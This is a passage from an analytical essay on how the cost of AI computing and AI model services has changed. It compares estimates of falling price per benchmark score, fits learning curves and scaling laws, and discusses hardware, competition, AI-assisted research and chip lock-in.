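Demand for AI computing has also outrun supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it is based on counts that mix large and small models. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply in November.

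Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its memory chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimated that for 64K and 256K chips, this had about the same effect as a 25% increase in Japanese producers' costs. Firms kept learning despite the restriction, and later generations of memory were far cheaper per bit.

If scarcity is the main cause this time, prices should fall back towards their old trend once new factories open, which takes years. In the meantime, a forecast that starts from the latest price, as Farmer and Lafond's does, would be too high. If prices stay high when factories have spare capacity and margins are back to normal, manufacturing has become more expensive. The evidence for that is much stronger for transistors than for memory, because the transistor plateau began around 2012 and cannot result from a shortage that began in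 2025.

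## Cost trends in AI services

Memory chips became more expensive in 2025, but the cost of running AI models at a given level of performance kept falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost falls 13-fold a year, about six times the historical rate for computing. Other researchers have found falls of 5-fold, 40% and 7% a year. A learning curve fitted to AI will have a very different learning rate depending on which of these figures is used.

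### Why the estimates differ

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. It covers five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

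The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. It fell fastest when models had only just reached the score, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it was falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Costs also sometimes stayed nearly flat for long periods. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

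Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower fall in cost of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and regressed cost on score and date. Their estimate for software engineering rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 1.5-fold rise to a 32-fold fall, which is too wide to show whether the cost fell at all.

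Zhu's hedonic index covers the whole market rather than only its cheapest models. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and estimated that, at constant capability, list prices per token fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%), between January 2025 and July 2026. A matched-model index of the same market fell by only 7% a year. As with Intel's processors, sellers mostly leave the price of an existing model alone and release a better one at a similar price. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, so Zhu attributes the entire quality-adjusted fall to the greater capability of the models on sale.

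| Source | What stays constant | Unit | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, reached the cheapest way | Question | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, among cost-efficient models | Benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Estimated capability, across the market | Token | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | Token | 1.07-fold |

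These could all be right at once. Suppose last year's only model scored 75% on a test, cost $10 per million tokens and used 10,000 tokens per question, so each question cost 10 cents. This year its price is the same, but two new models are available. A small one also scores 75%, but it costs $2 per million tokens and uses 2,500 tokens per question, so each question costs half a cent. A new flagship scores 90%, costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens per question, so each question costs 20 cents.

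A matched-model index would record no change. The lowest price for a score of 75% has fallen 5-fold per token and 20-fold per question, while someone who always buys the best model now pays twice as much per question. Buyers of the best models have faced rising costs in practice too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

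Looking only at the cheapest models explains less of the gap than one might expect. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models above the January 2025 median capability fell by 0.46 a year in logs, slightly slower than the index for the whole market. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or 2.3-fold a year. Differences in token use may explain much of the rest, although they can make the estimated fall either faster or slower. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and Gundlach and colleagues think that counting these extra tokens is one reason they found a slower fall than earlier studies of token prices. Roodman's method allows the cheapest reasoning setting and token budget for each score, which favours a faster fall. The studies also cover different months and different scores.

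Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the result was too uncertain to show whether that price had risen or fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so the result is not evidence against the 13-fold fall. A company blog post, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, used measured costs per task and concluded that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

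The scores are a weak point in all of this work, because a model may have seen the test questions in training. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found that six behaved differently for later models, in a way consistent with such contamination. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but the estimated annual fall in price shrank from between 0.51 and 0.89, depending on the statistical method, to between 0.34 and 0.38. A price index depends on how far apart the models are, not just on their order. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy and warn against treating their numbers as exact.

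Half of the fall in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a wide range for any forecast from such a short and uneven record.

These are also prices, and providers' costs may move differently. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that providers' cost of running a trillion-parameter model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, or at least 37% a year. The forecast holds model size constant, so it excludes savings from using a smaller model to get the same answer.

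### Fitting Wright's law to AI

Like these studies, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) relates prices to time rather than to cumulative output. It tests the general form of Moore's law by fitting exponential trends to 62 historical token prices. The fit was poor, and the date explained 19% of the variation in price among cheap models, 31% among mid-priced models and only 3% among the most expensive. But Du grouped the models by price, so a flagship model that dropped below $5 per million tokens left the most expensive group, and the price of that group could hardly have fallen far.

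To fit Wright's law, an analyst needs a measure of experience. Tokens served would be the natural choice if companies learn by running their models, and chips shipped would be suitable if hardware makers do the learning. Training compute, the total computation used to build models, is closer to Arrow's cumulative investment, since developers face new problems with each new model.

If cost falls 13-fold a year and cumulative output grows tenfold, the learning exponent by Sahal's ratio is ln 13 / ln 10, or 1.11. Since 2^(−1.11) is 0.46, the learning rate is 54%. If cumulative output grows only fourfold, the exponent is 1.85 and the learning rate is 72%.

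Both growth rates are assumptions, but tenfold matches the estimate for tokens from Epoch AI, which rests on counts for Google and for all providers together. Its estimate for inference capacity was 3.4-fold. Fourfold is a reasonable guess for training compute, because Anthropic's spending on compute of all kinds has grown about that fast, according to Epoch AI. Combining these growth rates with three of the price estimates gives very different learning rates:

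| Measure of experience | Yearly growth | Learning rate if cost falls 13-fold | If cost falls 5-fold | If cost falls 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served | 10-fold | 54% | 38% | 14% |
| Training compute (assumed) | 4-fold | 72% | 55% | 23% |
| Inference capacity | 3.4-fold | 77% | 60% | 25% |

Wright's 20% learning rate for airplanes falls within this range, but so do most other reported rates. Nobody yet has a good reason to prefer one cell to another.

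Reverse causation is a serious problem because people use more AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose research alone cuts costs 13-fold a year, and buyers use about 0.9% more tokens for every 1% fall in price. Token use would then grow tenfold a year, and the plot would show a learning rate of 54% even if nobody had learned anything from serving tokens. A shift towards smaller, cheaper models would also raise the token count, which would look like a surge in experience.

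Learning could produce a slowdown like the one in Roodman and Bye's data, but it doesn't easily explain the size of the third-year fall. If each level of performance is a separate product, as each generation of memory chip was, its cumulative output doubles quickly at first and more slowly later, so its cost should fall quickly and then slowly. With constant output, however, the cumulative total grows by only half in the third year, and a 4.7-fold fall in that year would need a learning rate of 93%. For a lower learning rate to explain the fall, output at that level would still have to be growing fast. Roodman and Bye suggest a simpler explanation, that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

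Open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published, offer a better test. Many companies host the same open-weight model on the same kinds of chip, but some serve far more tokens than others. If the busier hosts cut their costs faster, they are probably learning from production, since the model is the same for all of them. A researcher would need the hosts' costs rather than their prices, because prices also depend on competition.

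### How scaling laws differ from learning curves

AI researchers have their own power law, called a scaling law, which relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. NVIDIA's *What Drives AI Inference Profitability?* describes the original version as covering the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the amount of computing. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05.

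On logarithmic paper this is a straight line like Wright's, but much flatter. Doubling the compute lowers the error by about 3.4%, so a 20% reduction takes about 87 times as much compute.

The main difference between a scaling law and a learning curve, more than the flatter slope, is that a scaling law does not involve accumulated experience. The hundredth airplane is cheaper to build because of the 99 before it, but if a company trains ten models with the same method and the same compute, the law predicts the same error for all ten. It describes how much a bigger training budget reduces error at a given state of knowledge, which makes it more like a production function than a learning curve. Learning would shift the whole line. In 2022, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting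 the balance gave a better model for the same compute.

Scaling laws have an advantage as evidence because researchers choose how much compute each training run gets, much as psychologists choose how long their subjects practise. The relationship between compute and error therefore cannot result from reverse causation or from two trends that happen to coincide. It is uncertain whether the relationship holds for much larger runs, and whether lower error leads to useful abilities.

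Models also score higher when they use more compute to answer each question, again with diminishing returns. This is why a fixed level of performance can get cheaper while the best available performance gets more expensive. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but improving the score by 1% takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, they found that scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as the raw trend.

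### What has made AI cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. They therefore treated the fall in price among open-weight models as technical progress and attributed any faster fall in the market as a whole to shrinking profit margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they took to be 30% a year for the same performance.

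For the science questions, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in cost is the product of estimated factors of 1.15 from competition, 1.43 from hardware and 3.2 from algorithms. For mathematics, the corresponding factors are 2.5, 1.43 and 3.3, for an 11.7-fold yearly fall. "Algorithms" here means everything not attributed to competition or hardware, including better training data. The estimates are rough, and the 90% interval for the science figure of 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

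Du reached a more extreme result, attributing 104% of the fall to software and architecture and a slightly negative share to hardware. But the 104% is a Solow residual, so it also includes lower margins and subsidies. The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues is more believable, especially since AI chips have been getting cheaper for the same performance.

Some of the algorithmic gains come from two known techniques. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, which cuts the calculation per token about 18-fold compared with using them all. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this raises the output of the same chips by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A company can use either technique without having served many tokens before, but it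 gains more from them if it serves a lot.

A third technique moves spending from running models to training them. In a 2024 post, the investment firm a16z noted that developers were training models on far more text than the scaling laws recommend for a given training budget. Suppose a large model costs $50 million to train and 2 cents per query to run, while a smaller one trained on more text reaches the same score for $80 million and 1 cent. The smaller model is cheaper overall after 3 billion queries. A company that expects heavy use will therefore choose it, just as the chemical company did more research on products that already sold well. Price studies count the lower running cost but leave out the extra $30 million.

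Ordinary economies of scale matter too, because a chip can read the model's parameters once and use them for many users' requests. In Epoch AI's simplified model of one 72-chip system, serving 100 users at once instead of 10 cuts the time per request by almost 90%. The gain stops at about 870 users, when calculation becomes the bottleneck. A small provider's costs could therefore follow something like a steep learning curve as it grows, but the largest providers must have used up most of this gain long ago.

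Competition has lowered some prices. Du reports that DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at 55 cents per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. This gap doesn't prove, as Du claims, that the higher price reflected market power rather than cost, because DeepSeek's model may have been cheaper to run. Du also dates a shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price cuts to May 2024. The evidence for that date is weaker than it looks, because Du chose the date with the strongest apparent break and then applied an ordinary significance test.

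Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses and that investors are in effect paying part of their customers' bills. He expected the curve to be much flatter if the figures included these losses. Subsidies may well affect the level of prices, but they can't explain much of a fall that continues for years. If a company starts by charging its full cost and ends by charging half of it, the price falls 2-fold, once. For subsidies alone to make the price fall 13-fold a year for two years, the company would have to end up charging less than 1% of its cost. Shrinking margins have a similar limit, since the company starts to lose money once its margin falls below zero.

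Sales might also lower costs by paying for research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A company could hardly justify such spending without expecting very large sales. Lafond and colleagues measured this broad kind of effect in wartime, when orders led to investment as well as practice. For AI, nobody has measured how much of the research would have happened with fewer customers, and investors' money makes research less dependent on current sales than it would be in a mature industry.

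### When AI does the research

AI models now help to develop better AI models, much as machine tools have long helped to make better machine tools. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether this feedback could make progress accelerate even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the paper's model, AI improves in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

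The efficiency part works like a learning curve with cumulative research effort in place of cumulative production. Tadepalli estimates an exponent of 1.07, which implies that each doubling of cumulative research effort lowers the compute needed for a given piece of research by 52%. The 95% interval for the exponent, 0.45 to 2.52, implies a reduction of 27% to 83% per doubling.

An exponent of 1 is the dividing line, as it was in Arrow's growth model. Above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research, which is more than enough for the next doubling. Below 1, each round of progress adds less research than the next round requires, and growth slows down. Each discovery can be made only once, and researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

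Research tasks depend on each other, so efficiency alone is not enough. On Tadepalli's assumptions, if AI can do half of them, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about 6-fold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Progress accelerated in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurement would help to settle whether progress will accelerate, as well as which price index is right for AI. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress however cheap AI labour becomes.

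This feedback is an unusually direct way for production to lower costs, because a company uses some of the tokens it produces to improve its next model. Total tokens served is still a poor measure of experience, because only the tokens that researchers use would count. But if the effect grows, a curve fitted to past prices will underestimate how fast prices fall.

### The hardware lottery

AI could also be getting cheaper along a path set by an early accident. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had worked out most of the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran the networks slowly. The field took off only after researchers began training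 them on graphics chips, which companies had designed for video games. Light-water reactors also began with a different use.

Developers now adapt their algorithms to the chips. As Epoch AI explains, DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text so far. This roughly quadruples one part of the calculation for each token but greatly reduces the data that the chip has to read from memory, so it makes sense only on chips that calculate much faster than they fetch data. Rosenberg would have recognised it as a response to a bottleneck. Hooker worries that ideas which no current chip runs well never get this kind of effort.

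Software can also tie developers to one company's chips. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming graphics chips, in 2007, and researchers spent years writing code for it. In Arthur's model, each further sale would make it harder for a rival to attract the next buyer. But the model assumes that buyers are small, and the largest buyers of AI chips could save enough by switching to cover the expense of rewriting their software. If a rival's chips did the same work for 10% less, a company with Anthropic's spending could save nearly $1 billion a quarter, enough to pay thousands of programmers. A university group that spends $100,000 a year would save $10,000, too little to pay one programmer for long.

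The large developers have used chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, processors it designs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. These shipments do not show how many buyers have left Nvidia, because Google has used TPUs for a decade. Huawei has built an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips, but the centre has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. On this evidence, lock-in to Nvidia is fairly weak for the biggest companies and probably much stronger for everyone else.

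Hooker's broader claim is harder to check. TPUs and Ascend chips specialise in the same matrix arithmetic as Nvidia's, so a developer who switches to them can keep the same kind of neural network. Finding out whether a different kind of algorithm would have been better would require comparable spending on chips and software designed for it. Nobody has spent that much, and the same is true of the alternatives to light-water reactors.
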